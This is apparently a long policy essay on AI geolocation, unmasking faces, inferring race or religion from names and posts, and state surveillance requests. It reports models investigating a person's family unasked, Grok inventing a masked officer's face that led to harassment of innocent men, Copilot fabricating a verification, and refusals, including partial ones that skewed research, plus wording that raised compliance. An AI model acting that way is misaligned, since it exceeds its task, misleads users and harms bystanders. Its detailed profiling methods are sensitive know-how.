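In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, written for Bellingcat in October, Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested Anthropic's conclusion. They gave each model 52 photographs that had never been online, many of them deliberately hard, and asked for one pair of coordinates per photograph. GeoGuessr's scoring gives almost the same points for an error of 500 metres as for one of 5 kilometres, so they added a logarithmic score that rewards every tenfold improvement equally. Claude Opus, Claude Fable and Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photographs within 25 kilometres of the correct location, and several placed at least 10 within 1 kilometre, but none came close to finding the exact spot every time.

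These results agree fairly well. A current model will often find the right district and sometimes the right street, though its answer alone may not show which. A person can check the proposed place. 澎湃新闻's *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), by the fact-checkers of a Chinese news site, describes the usual method of comparing the landmarks, roads and terrain in a picture with satellite maps until the coordinates are certain. The models save people most of the slow search for a candidate among all the world's streets, and checking one takes only minutes.

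### Private photographs

AI saves the same work for people who aren't reporters. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) mentions possible defences and describes an experiment with 50 highly private selfies from the internet, in which OpenAI's o3 inferred the location much more accurately than people without special training. The sample is small, but a larger study points the same way. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares 25 models, which did poorly on generic street views but reached 61% accuracy on pictures resembling social media posts. People photograph things that interest them, and these are easier to locate than an average stretch of road.

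Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026) points out that removing the GPS data from a photo no longer hides where someone took it, and that most people don't know this. The campaign group lists covert surveillance and doxxing among the immediate risks, and investigative journalism as a possible benefit.

If a location estimate can be wrong by up to one kilometre, the search area is a circle of about 3.1 square kilometres, which holds nearly 16,000 people in a city with 5,000 residents per square kilometre. The circle alone isn't enough to find someone's home. But a man looking for his former wife knows what she looks like, what car she drives and perhaps which school their child would attend, so the circle may be the only other information he needs to find her.

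A model asked to find a place can also start identifying a person without being told to. In another experiment, Anthropic gave six models a week of old, pseudonymous tweets from each of 1,697 people and asked where each person lived. At least one model placed 135 of them, or 8%, reliably within a kilometre of home. Most of the 135 had named a dormitory, a street or a local venue, and Anthropic attributed 23 to luck. A real attacker would locate fewer than 8%, because they wouldn't know which of the six models to believe. The models also regularly tried to work out who the people were in order to locate them, which is more worrying. One person's post in memory of a grandmother included her surname, and two models searched for the surname or family records. Their answers were about 90 kilometres off, but nobody had asked them to investigate the family.

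### What reporters do with it

Reporters mostly use models to get started. Eliot Higgins, who founded Bellingcat, compared the change to "the difference between a hand whisk and an electric whisk" in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, and added that the cook still has to check the result. Postma told CJR that models help interpret details an investigator might not immediately catch, such as vegetation or an unfamiliar style of building. In the Tow Center's test, most of the models could read out-of-focus signs in a photograph of Los Angeles police firing tear gas and "less lethal" rounds at protesters, and could use them to find the exact location. A court or an editor would need to know that location before relying on the photograph as evidence of what the police did.

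The test also shows why reporters don't stop there. Seven chatbots were asked for the location, date and photographer of ten well-known press photographs, and only 14 of 280 answers got all three right. Copilot made up an investigation of a picture of an earthquake in Myanmar, including a calculation of the sun's position, and placed the scene in Moscow. Those models are from 2025, and their successors are much better at finding places. But a made-up account of how a model checked its answer is dangerous however accurate the model is, because it discourages the reader from checking again.

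Tracing officials and other powerful people requires different methods. According to a 2024 GIJN article, Jeremy Jojola, an investigative reporter in Denver, recommended ChatGPT for finding people to contact and for a first look at documents, but only at the start of a project and never as a source for readers. Researchers who identified more than 400 people in the Epstein files, the US government's records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, used face recognition with cautious settings. One of them explained in Indicator's *How researchers identified over 400 people in the Epstein files* that they accepted missing many people because leaving someone unnamed is much better than giving the wrong name. They still looked through 25,000 images by hand. The project is a good precedent for identifying people from their faces in the public interest, but it depended on months of careful checking,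 which a chat assistant can't require of its users.

### What refusals cost reporters

There are few public complaints about assistants refusing to help reporters with this work, which suggests that they don't refuse often. In Bellingcat's October test, one commercial geolocation service refused four of the 52 photographs as "not suitable for geolocation", and a Mistral model declined one for lack of information. Postma and Ramalho mention these refusals only in a note. The Tow Center found that chatbots declined more often when their slower research modes were off, but declining to guess a picture's origin may be honest.

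No survey appears to have asked journalists how often an assistant refuses to help them locate a scene or identify an official. Complaints about over-refusal in general are easier to find. According to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, developers and scientific researchers using Anthropic's programming tool filed more than 30 reports in April 2026, after the model's release, about harmless content that the safeguards had flagged.

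There is therefore little evidence that refusals hinder reporters, but the problem may be underreported. A reporter on deadline who gets a refusal will try another model and is unlikely to write about it. Those who can't easily switch, such as a local journalist with one free account, are also the least likely to be heard. The problem may also grow, because Anthropic has introduced classifiers, automatic filters that detect certain kinds of request, to block surveillance and weapons work on its platform. A reporter working out where militiamen filmed themselves beating prisoners asks almost the same questions as an intelligence officer selecting a target. Anthropic could have investigative journalists test how often the filters stop such a reporter, and it should publish the results.

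### The officer in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026 a masked officer of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports migrants, shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old American, in her car in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the shooting. The homeland security secretary said Good had been trying to run over officers. Visual investigations by Bellingcat and the New York Times contradicted that account, according to Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026). Analysts could compare the footage with the official account without knowing who the officer was.

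Many people wanted his name anyway. Users of the social network X uploaded frames from the videos and asked Grok, which answers requests there, to remove the mask. Grok filled in the hidden part of the face. It isn't clear whether Grok made every version in circulation, or who posted the first one, but a single post drew more than a million views. Tuquero (2026) reported in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that one Facebook post with such an image asked readers to identify the man and call the police immediately.

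By that night, people were sharing the picture with the name Steve Grove. At least two men with that name had nothing to do with the shooting. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* reports that one of them, a gun shop owner in Missouri, woke up to find his Facebook page under attack. Meta then removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal. The other was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, which said it was monitoring what it believed to be a coordinated disinformation campaign. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1334* (2026) records alleged harassment and damage to the reputations of both men.

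Nobody has established where the name came from. Gizmodo suggests that people may have run the invented face through face recognition and got false matches, or that someone may have picked up the publisher's name from the local newspaper. The first would explain why the shop owner resembled the picture, because a face search returns the real faces closest to the one submitted, even if that face is invented.

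### Why an invented face is no evidence

The video contains no record of the lower part of the officer's face because the mask covered it. An image generator fills such a gap with features that look plausible given the visible part and the millions of faces in its training data. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital image analysis at Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to invent facial details and can produce a clear picture "devoid of reality with respect to biometric identification".

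The rule for weighing evidence makes the problem precise. Let *E* be the discovery that some man resembles the generated face. Then

odds after *E* = odds before *E* × P(*E* if he is the officer) / P(*E* if he isn't).

For the mouth, jaw and chin, the two probabilities are the same once we compare men with similar eyes and build, because the generator never saw the officer's own mouth, jaw or chin. The fraction is 1, and the odds don't move. A resemblance around the eyes does carry some weight, but it was there in the original video and the generated picture adds nothing to it. Suppose that one American man in a thousand fits what the video showed. That leaves more than 100,000 candidates, and there are just as many after Grok has drawn a chin. (A model might do better with a film star, whose face it has learned from thousands of pictures. An unknown officer gives it nothing to remember.)

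The picture does make people more confident, because a sharp face doesn't look uncertain the way a blurred or half-covered one does. After the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, people used AI to sharpen the FBI's pictures of the suspect, and some were confused when the arrested man's mugshot looked nothing like the result. Asking another assistant to check a picture may not help. When Gizmodo showed Gemini one of the false pictures of the Minneapolis officer, Gemini answered that it was probably a real photograph. Detection tools are generally better at spotting wholly synthetic pictures than real ones that someone has partly altered, according to NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse January 2026* (2026), and a real video frame with a false chin is a partly altered picture.

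Other users asked Grok to "unblur" the faces of women and children in the Epstein files. Landymore reports in *Creeps Are Using Grok to Unblur Children's Faces in the Epstein Files* that Bellingcat found at least 20 different photographs that people had tried this on. The law required the Justice Department to hide those faces to protect victims. The German broadcaster DW notes that a blurred picture can sometimes retain real information, but that these requests produced invented faces and false leads. An assistant should refuse such requests because they accuse or expose a stranger when the tool fails and would expose a victim if it ever worked.

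Refusing to unmask the Minneapolis officer would not have deprived honest users of anything, since the picture they received contained no information about him, though refusing a request about another person nearly always deprives somebody of something. Grok could have explained that nobody can recover a hidden face from a video and offered to read any visible badge, unit marking or number on the vehicles.

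### How reporters found the name

The Star Tribune identified the officer the day after the shooting, and other newsrooms, including NPR, also named him. He could be identified without an image of his face because the homeland security secretary and the vice-president had both said publicly that a car had dragged the same officer the previous June. The details the vice-president gave matched a federal court filing about such an incident, and the filing named the officer, according to Tuquero.

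This was aggregation, since two public facts identified the man in the video only when combined. The same method unmasks a nurse who complains about her hospital, but the objection to it is weaker here because the subject was a public official, the act was a killing in the course of his duties, and officials had themselves supplied the first fact. Unlike with the generated face, anyone could check the conclusion by comparing the filing with the speech, and a newspaper could be held responsible for it.

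The identification was still an inference at the time, because federal officials hadn't confirmed it and two officers could in principle have had similar accidents. A careful assistant answering that day would have reported the newspapers' finding, the evidence for it and the fact that it was unconfirmed.

### Whether to name masked officers

The Department of Homeland Security refused to name the officer. "He acted according to his training," a spokeswoman told PolitiFact. When the Star Tribune published the name, the department told Gizmodo that the paper should be ashamed of its "reckless behavior" and delete the story immediately.

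There is a serious reason to keep the officer's name secret, although when the spokeswoman mentioned training she was defending the shooting, not the secrecy. The December test of Grok showed that a name can lead to a home address within minutes, which could endanger the officer's partner and children, who had no part in the shooting. What happened to the two Groves is good evidence for the department's fear. People who believed they had found the officer attacked the wrong men at once, and they would presumably have treated the right one no better. Accountability also doesn't always require publishing the name. Prosecutors can charge an officer who hasn't been publicly named, and naming him early can make a fair trial harder.

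On the other side, the public is entitled to examine how officials use the state's power, most clearly when they kill someone, and that is hard to do when the officer is anonymous. The argument for leaving the matter to prosecutors depends on the public trusting the investigation, and state and federal officials already disagreed over this one. The name also lets people connect the shooting with the officer's record. A car had dragged him seven months earlier, and whether he should have been armed and standing in front of another one is a fair question about how ICE deploys its staff. The vice-president cited the earlier incident in the officer's defence, and it would be odd if only the officer's defenders could discuss it.

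Official silence may have kept the false accusations going, but it didn't start them. The false face and name were circulating within hours, sooner than most police forces would release a name under any policy.

The two sides disagree more about naming the officer than about what usually follows, which is a search for the officer's home. Hardly anyone who wants officers to be accountable needs to know where they live. The better rule is that the identity of an officer who has killed someone on duty is a public matter once solid evidence establishes it, while the officer's home address and family stay private. A provider can apply that rule without taking a side on American immigration policy. Its assistant can repeat a name that responsible newsrooms have published, explain how they identified the officer, and refuse to say where the officer lives.

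The case is different for an officer who merely stood in a line at a raid. If a user uploads 40 pictures of masked agents and asks for their names, the likely result is a list, and the assistant can't tell from the list whether it will be used to investigate the agents or to visit them. The assistant should decline to identify them, but it can explain how to file a complaint that cites a badge number.

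### Place and person, checking and producing

An assistant should first distinguish between locating a place and locating a person. "Where is this burning hospital?" is about an event, and the answer exposes nobody's private life. A reporter needs the most precise location the model can give, along with the clues behind it so that someone can check them on a map. "Where is this woman standing?" is a request for a person's location, and an assistant should name only a country or region, if it answers at all.

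The picture usually shows whether the user is trying to locate a scene or a person, but a user can crop a woman out of a photograph and leave only her street and balcony. An assistant that located every scene would find her home. To reduce this risk, an assistant can be more careful with windows, gardens and front doors than with squares and crowds, and it can consider what the user has already written about the person who lives there. Some users who crop photographs this way will still get the location. Refusing to locate any street would stop more of them, but it would also prevent people who document wars from using the assistant to locate streets.

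An assistant should also consider how old the picture is. Locating a crater from a rocket strike last month helps an investigator, but if someone is filming a shelter right now, its position could help whoever is shelling it. For live footage of people in danger, the assistant should give only a rough area.

The second distinction is between checking an identity that the user proposes and producing one. A reporter who already has a name from a source may ask whether the dates in a court filing fit what the vice-president said. The assistant is then testing evidence it did not produce, and the most useful result is often negative. An assistant that could establish that the shop owner had never worked for ICE would have spared him trouble. The assistant should explain that a mismatch can rule a person out, but a match only makes the identification more likely.

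If the user can keep guessing, checking names becomes a way to identify someone, because a user who submits 50 names and asks about each one will eventually get a match. The assistant should therefore check a name only if the question is about something an official did in an official role and the user provides some evidence besides a face. The reporter with the court filing meets both conditions, while the man on the train who thinks he knows the stranger's name meets neither.

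The cases differ on the severity test. Locating a news scene rarely hurts anyone, but locating a private home from a photograph can lead to violence against a household that can only escape by moving. An invented face can bring the same violence on any man who resembles it, and the picture can't be withdrawn once a million people have seen it. The cases also differ on the licensing questions. When asked to locate a photograph, the provider doesn't know the end-user, but the scene often indicates the end-use, and the provider can attach a condition by answering less precisely. In Minneapolis, the end-user was anyone on X, and the end-use was plain from the request to unmask a man whom an angry public was looking for. The result could reach everyone at once, and xAI had been warned four months earlier by the false pictures after Kirk's murder. A general-purpose assistant should therefore locate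 public scenes for anyone, give only vague answers about private homes and places of ongoing danger, help to check evidence about an official's public acts, and never invent a face that the camera didn't record and present it as the person's own.

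## Guessing race, religion or age: profiling and fairness research

Someone who has a person's name may want to know traits that the person never disclosed to them, such as religion or sexual orientation. A model can guess such traits without a photo of the person's face. It may need only the name, or a few hundred posts about everyday topics such as commuting and car repairs.

### What ordinary posts give away

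*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive test of how well language models guess personal traits from text. The researchers collected comments by 520 Reddit users and had nine models guess eight traits, including age, sex, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess was right 85% of the time. In one example, a user complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 guesses Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. After a commercial tool removed every place name it could find, GPT-4 still guessed 55% of locations correctly, down from 86%.

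The researchers created the answer key by reading the comments, so the 85% measures agreement with careful human readers, not with the users. Race and religion weren't among the eight traits.

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides profiling among four agents that plan the work, fetch posts, extract details and resolve contradictions. On Twitter accounts with known owners, the six models tested got 82% to 91% of traits right, though a separate instance of GPT-4 graded the results for public figures. Each profile cost about 59 cents and took half a minute, compared with about an hour for a person. On Reddit, the agents inferred an average of 86 traits per user, and more than half of all the traits were sensitive, such as health problems or family troubles. Lermen and colleagues found, using their own method, that details like these can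 also lead to the account owner's name.

More recently, *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) traced each guess back to the posts behind it. It got 85% of ages and sexes right for 208 real Reddit users, typically relying on about 3% of a user's posts, or about a dozen of the average user's 450 comments. Those comments alone were enough for a correct guess 52% of the time, against 7.5% for the same number picked at random. An assistant could therefore help people protect themselves by pointing out the dozen or so comments worth editing.

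This kind of guessing will remain possible even if assistants refuse to do it. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) found in *Hidden Signals in Language* that even simple statistical classifiers can often guess a Reddit user's gender, country or personality type better than chance. But using those classifiers takes training data and programming skill, which people don't need when they can just ask an assistant.

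### How weak clues add up

In an example from *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), a writer who never states a personal trait complains about traffic near "Industrial Area", a crowded mall just before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer) and the price of karak, a milky tea. The writer also remembers coming home from school in 2010 to watch the Asian Games. Industrial Area is a district of Doha, and someone who was at school in 2010 is now roughly 22 to 34. The paper also treats the tea and snacks as a sign that the writer is male, which is a much weaker inference. Anyone who lives in Doha may tell the time by the prayers, so a model that takes the mention of Maghrib as a sign that the writer is Muslim could be wrong.

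Each clue multiplies the odds that a person belongs to a group. If 10% of a forum's users belong to a religious minority, and a clue is twice as common in their posts as in everyone else's, one such clue raises the odds that a user belongs to the minority from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18%. Five such clues raise the odds to 32:9, or 78%, though none of them would be convincing alone.

This works only if the clues are independent. Someone who mentions a month of fasting will probably also mention the feast at the end of it, so the feast adds little evidence. A model that counts both as independent evidence will overestimate the probability that its guess is right.

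### Stereotypes as evidence

A model also has to link a clue to a trait, and some of those links are stereotypes. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) obtained complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed the messages in which people described themselves and had Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, guess the traits of the remaining 1,057 users.

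The model correctly guessed the gender of 89% of the men but only half of the women, largely because it treated questions about programming or finance as a sign that the person asking was a man. It guessed the wrong country for about half of the Pakistanis, often the United States or Britain, because it associated fluent English and technical skill with the West. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group.

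Newer models may do better, but errors like these don't cancel out, because they fall on the same kinds of people every time. The model would misjudge a Pakistani woman who writes software on two counts, and any company that used its guesses to choose which job advertisements to show her would repeat the mistake.

Zaman and Garimella also tested whether the model could guess the religion of 212 Indian volunteers, and found that YouTube searches were more revealing than chats. They had recorded the volunteers' caste too, but chose not to test whether the model could guess it because they feared legitimizing automated caste profiling.

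### Why fairness researchers need the same guesses

If a bank turns down Black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones, its records may not show it, because many banks don't know their applicants' race. Outside mortgage lending, US law has generally barred lenders from asking. Researchers who study hiring, health care or policing often have the same problem. They can survey people afterwards, but many won't reply, so researchers usually guess race from the names and addresses in the records.

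The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes its two ingredients. One is the share of people with a given surname who belong to each race, usually from the US census. The other is the share of each race's whole population that lives in the person's area. The method multiplies them:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

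The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results until they add up to 100%.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. One of them lives in an area that is home to 1 in every 10,000 members of group A and 4 in every 10,000 members of group B. Multiplying each surname share by the matching number per 10,000 gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for B. Dividing each by their sum, 2.2, gives a 27% chance that the person belongs to A and a 73% chance for B, so adding the address changes the best guess from A to B.

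The method assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. It also relies heavily on the address. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, found that BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest parts of North Carolina and over 65% in the richest, because it treats living in a mostly white area as evidence of being white. An audit of loans could therefore miss most prosperous Black applicants.

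### From guesses to a measured gap

If 100 people share the surname and area in the example, labeling each person with the more likely group makes all 100 Bs. Adding up their probabilities instead gives 27 As and 73 Bs, which should be about right, but it doesn't show which people are As.

*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) shows the same effect in Florida's voter file, where people state their own race. Labelling each voter with a single race overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4.

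Labels also hide discrimination. With two groups, and if the outcome depends on race and area but not on the name itself, Chasalow and colleagues show that

measured gap = true gap × (1 − *a* − *b*),

where *a* is the share of people labelled A who are really B, and *b* is the share labelled B who are really A. If *a* is 20% and *b* is 15%, a 10-point gap in loan approvals looks like 6.5 points. According to *STRATA* (2025), earlier research found that BISG's errors can shrink the measured gap in small-business loan approvals by as much as 43%. A lender could pass an audit that it ought to fail.

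Replacing race labels with probabilities can make estimates of racial gaps less accurate, depending on how the probabilities are used. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested several methods on about 20,000 North Carolina voters whose race and party were known. In this sample, the share of registered Democrats was 53 points higher among Black voters than among white voters. Labels understated that gap by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool. Using probabilities as simple weights understated it more, by 58% to 81%, because this method credits part of each person's party choice to groups they don't belong to.

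BIRDiE, a method introduced in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), came within three points of the true gap. It uses the outcomes themselves to refine the race probabilities, and it assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who share an area and other known characteristics. That is plausible for party registration but much less so for hiring, where a recruiter reads the name and may react to it directly. Researchers still need some assumption of this kind. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that guesses from proxies such as names and addresses generally can't determine a disparity by themselves.

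### How language models compare

Language models can use first names and don't need a census table. In Dasanaike's Florida sample, which had equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 84% correctly and BISG 68%. The gap was largest for Black voters, of whom Gemini labelled 82% correctly and BISG 49%. Gemini's errors on Black voters also didn't clearly increase with neighbourhood income.

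Models can also sort people into categories that the US census doesn't use. Gemini correctly classified 129 of 130 Indian members of parliament as Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe, though its training data may have included information about some of them. In Lebanon it correctly guessed the religious sect of 64% of voters. Its accuracy ranged from 97% for Armenian Orthodox voters to 12% for Roman Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians.

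This flexibility helps researchers in countries without suitable census data, but it would equally help an official compile a list of a religious minority. Dasanaike's *ethnicity inference bench*, a web page of test results from March 2026, estimates that labelling a million names with Gemini 3 Flash would cost $74.

Models differ a good deal in how well they guess race from names, and a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it does so. From names alone, GPT-5.4 identified only about a third of the Black voters in a North Carolina sample as Black, while Gemini 3 Flash identified 95%. The sample had only about 20 Black voters, so the exact figures mean little.

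Models also make mistakes that checking a census table would prevent. When Chasalow and colleagues asked a language model to list typical Asian surnames, it included "Lee", although most Florida voters with that surname are white or Black.

Pipal and colleagues found a smaller advantage for language models. Pyethnicity, a free program trained on voter files, labeled 78.5% of voters correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly labeled 78.6% of those it did not refuse to label. When pyethnicity was wrong, the three language models tested were right at most about a fifth of the time. If an assistant refuses to help with an audit in the United States, the researcher can therefore use free software and lose little accuracy. Most other countries have no such software, so a refusal there hinders research more.

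### When a model refuses a researcher

The best evidence of refusals also comes from Pipal and colleagues. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, for the race of each North Carolina voter, it labelled only half. It openly refused for 21% and answered "Unknown" for most of the rest. "Unknown" may be an honest answer about an ambiguous name, and the researchers couldn't tell how many of these answers came from safety training.

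Haiku left 75% of Black voters unlabeled, but only 18% of Hispanic voters. A researcher who relied on its labels would have concluded that 10% of the sample was Black, when the true figure was 25%. White voters in the sample were on average four years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels made the difference look like ten years. A partial refusal can do more damage than a complete one because the researcher may not realize there is a problem and may publish the result.

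Small changes to the request had a large effect on the share of names that Haiku labelled. Adding the voter's county, which helps identify the person, cut the share to 31%. In a trial with 200 names, stating that the labels would be combined for academic research raised the share from 50% to 82% but made the labels less accurate. Anyone can type that statement, including an official with a list of names, so it doesn't protect the people on the list.

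*The Model Hears You* (2025) reports that a GPT-4 voice model refused every plain request to name a speaker's ethnicity, including one that mentioned studying the harm done by stereotypes. This is weaker evidence that refusals hinder research, because each request concerned a single student or defendant. Models in 2023 had the opposite problem of refusing too rarely. Staab and colleagues found that they refused 0% to 11% of requests to profile Reddit users, depending on the company.

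Apart from such tests, fairness researchers have publicly reported few refusals. Some may not ask at all, because OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid guessing people's sensitive attributes and make no obvious exception for audits.

AI companies need this kind of research too. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes a test of whether ChatGPT's answers changed with the gender or race that a user's name suggests. The answers were equally accurate for all groups, though some responses differed. OpenAI could run the test without deciding any user's race, because it measured how the model responded to the name.

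### European law on sorting people

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that sort individual people by their biometric data, such as faces, voices or ways of walking, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list doesn't include age or sex. The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering a lawfully acquired set of biometric data, so a developer may check that a collection of training photographs includes enough dark-skinned faces. It also exempts some sorting of biometric data in law enforcement.

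The Act bans software that guesses people's religion from their faces. Names and posts aren't biometric data, so the ban doesn't apply to software that guesses religion from surnames, even if that software is more accurate.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fills much of that gap. It forbids organisations from processing data that reveal a person's race, religion, politics, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, information that the person has clearly made public, and research under a law that provides safeguards. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the protection extends to data that reveal these traits indirectly. The case concerned declarations of interests in Lithuania, in which the name of an official's partner could disclose the official's sexual orientation.

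In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct. A company therefore can't defend a list of supposed Muslims by arguing that its guesses are poor. The court also held that the company's aim doesn't matter. Taken literally, that could make every staff list sensitive, because most surnames suggest ethnic origin. It is unclear where the limit lies.

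The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, so it probably doesn't apply to a man who asks an assistant about his neighbour's religion, but it does apply to the company that provides the assistant.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, process sensitive data to find and correct bias. They may do this only if other data won't suffice, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

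### Guessing a user's age to protect them

Some guesses are meant to help the person they concern. In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting which ChatGPT users are under 18, using signals such as the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active and their stated age. If the system estimates that a user is probably a minor, or can't tell, ChatGPT limits material such as graphic violence and sexual role-play. An adult restricted by mistake can restore full access by proving their age, for instance with a selfie.

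This differs from most profiling because OpenAI makes the guess about its own user and needn't tell anyone else, and because a mistake usually causes an adult some irritation and a few minutes' delay. The same guess would be far more dangerous if a stranger could ask for it, because some adults look for children online.

The system will still wrongly flag many adults. In a hypothetical case where 5% of users are minors, and the system catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults, about half of the people flagged would be adults. Those adults would have to either accept a restricted service or submit a picture of their face, which has the drawbacks of any identity check. OpenAI should publish the real error rates and not use the predictions for anything else, such as advertising.

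Guessing age from a stranger's photograph, a feature that Microsoft withdrew from its face service, has less to recommend it.

### Group totals and named people

An assistant could help with estimates about groups but refuse to label named people. This fits the researcher's need well, because an auditor wants to know whether a bank treats groups differently and doesn't need the race of any particular applicant. Labeling individuals also gives worse estimates of the gap between groups.

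It is hard to separate group totals from guesses about individuals, because BISG, the standard American method, calculates a probability for every person before it produces a total. An assistant that runs the calculation itself can withhold those probabilities and report only the total. If it writes a program for the researcher to run, the researcher will have them. Refusing to write a BISG program would protect almost nobody, because free software already does the calculation. For religion or caste in a country with no such software, the assistant would supply most of the capability, so it should report only totals.

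Totals can also reveal information about individuals. Suppose a manager uploads the names of 40 employees and learns that an estimated 8.0 are Muslim. The manager removes one name, asks again and gets 7.1. The difference, 0.9, is the model's estimate of the probability that the removed employee is Muslim. To prevent this, the assistant can require large groups, round its totals and decline to analyse a list nearly identical to an earlier one.

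A total can also hurt people without labelling any of them. A police chief deciding which streets to raid needs only a count for each street. An audit is different because it compares how often an institution did something to members of each group, such as approving their loans or stopping their cars. A street-by-street count of a minority shows only where its members live, and the assistant should decline to produce one from names. National or regional estimates carry much less risk, and researchers need them to study questions such as whether a parliament resembles its voters.

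### Traits people state and traits others guess

An assistant could also distinguish between what people have stated about themselves and what someone else infers. If a senator's official biography mentions that she is Jewish, the assistant can repeat it and name the source, but otherwise it shouldn't try to work out her religion from her surname and holiday greetings. This distinction is easy to explain and spares people false guesses that they might find hard to disprove.

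But people state things to particular audiences. A man may mention in a support forum that he is gay without having told his employer. A colleague who learns this from an assistant receives it on different terms from the forum's members, a distinction central to contextual integrity. Collecting such statements into a list is worse, because in some countries even an accurate list could get people killed. The fact that a private person has stated a trait somewhere is therefore not enough to justify repeating it. The assistant should also consider whether the person meant it for the general public.

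The assistant can answer harmless questions about names, such as whether Nguyen is a Vietnamese surname. Asking whether the Mr Nguyen next door is a Buddhist is different because it calls for a guess about a particular person's religion. When users ask what their own posts reveal, the assistant can point to the revealing passages and name the kind of trait at risk without guessing the trait itself, as it can with a whistleblower's draft.

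The first of the two lines is better for research, and the second is better for questions about one person. An assistant can apply both without knowing who the user is.

On the severity test, a guess about religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation can lead to dismissal, prison or violence, whether or not it is right. A model can sort a whole electorate for very little money, and nobody can recall a list once others have copied it. On the licensing questions, the end-user may be an auditor or a security service, and both may upload the same file of names, so the file alone doesn't reveal the end-use. The provider can't claim ignorance, because Staab and colleagues warned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in 2023. Unlike with a home address, the provider can remove much of the danger and still give honest users what they need, on the condition that they receive totals instead of individual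 labels. A general-purpose assistant should therefore help anyone measure how institutions treat groups, decline to guess the sensitive traits of named or identifiable people, and say when it is leaving people out, so that its refusals don't distort the results. Institutions could apply for access when their researchers need individual labels, for instance to check a new method against people's own answers.

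## Governments as users: surveillance requests and the 2026 Pentagon dispute

OpenAI publishes threat reports on misuse that led it to ban accounts. Several concern people, apparently working for the Chinese state, who wanted help with surveillance.

### Accounts linked to the Chinese state

In February 2025, OpenAI described an operation that claimed to monitor social media and send Chinese security services live reports on protests in the West. The people behind it used OpenAI's tools to debug code and write descriptions for sales pitches, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

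OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes more such users. One wanted project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan six social networks for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another wanted a proposal for a system to give early warning when certain Uyghurs, members of a mostly Muslim minority in western China, were travelling. The system would compare transport bookings with police records and flag people classed as "high-risk", which the proposal didn't define. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI couldn't establish whether any government body had used either system.

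Other users asked about particular critics. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them public information that didn't identify the funders or the organisers. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the model declined to look further or found nothing. If it found nothing, a model with better search tools might have named the funders or organisers.

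OpenAI banned the accounts but hasn't explained how it found them. Keeping the method secret makes it harder for such users to adapt, but outsiders then can't judge how many similar accounts the company missed. OpenAI describes the cases as a limited snapshot of individuals using ChatGPT, not evidence that whole agencies have adopted it.

Reports in February 2026 described similar requests. Accounts that probably originated in China asked for information about Americans and the locations of federal buildings, according to Carrier Management (2026). Another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on covert operations against opponents at home and abroad, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*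 (2026). Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, told reporters that the case revealed a lot about China's strategy for "transnational repression", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

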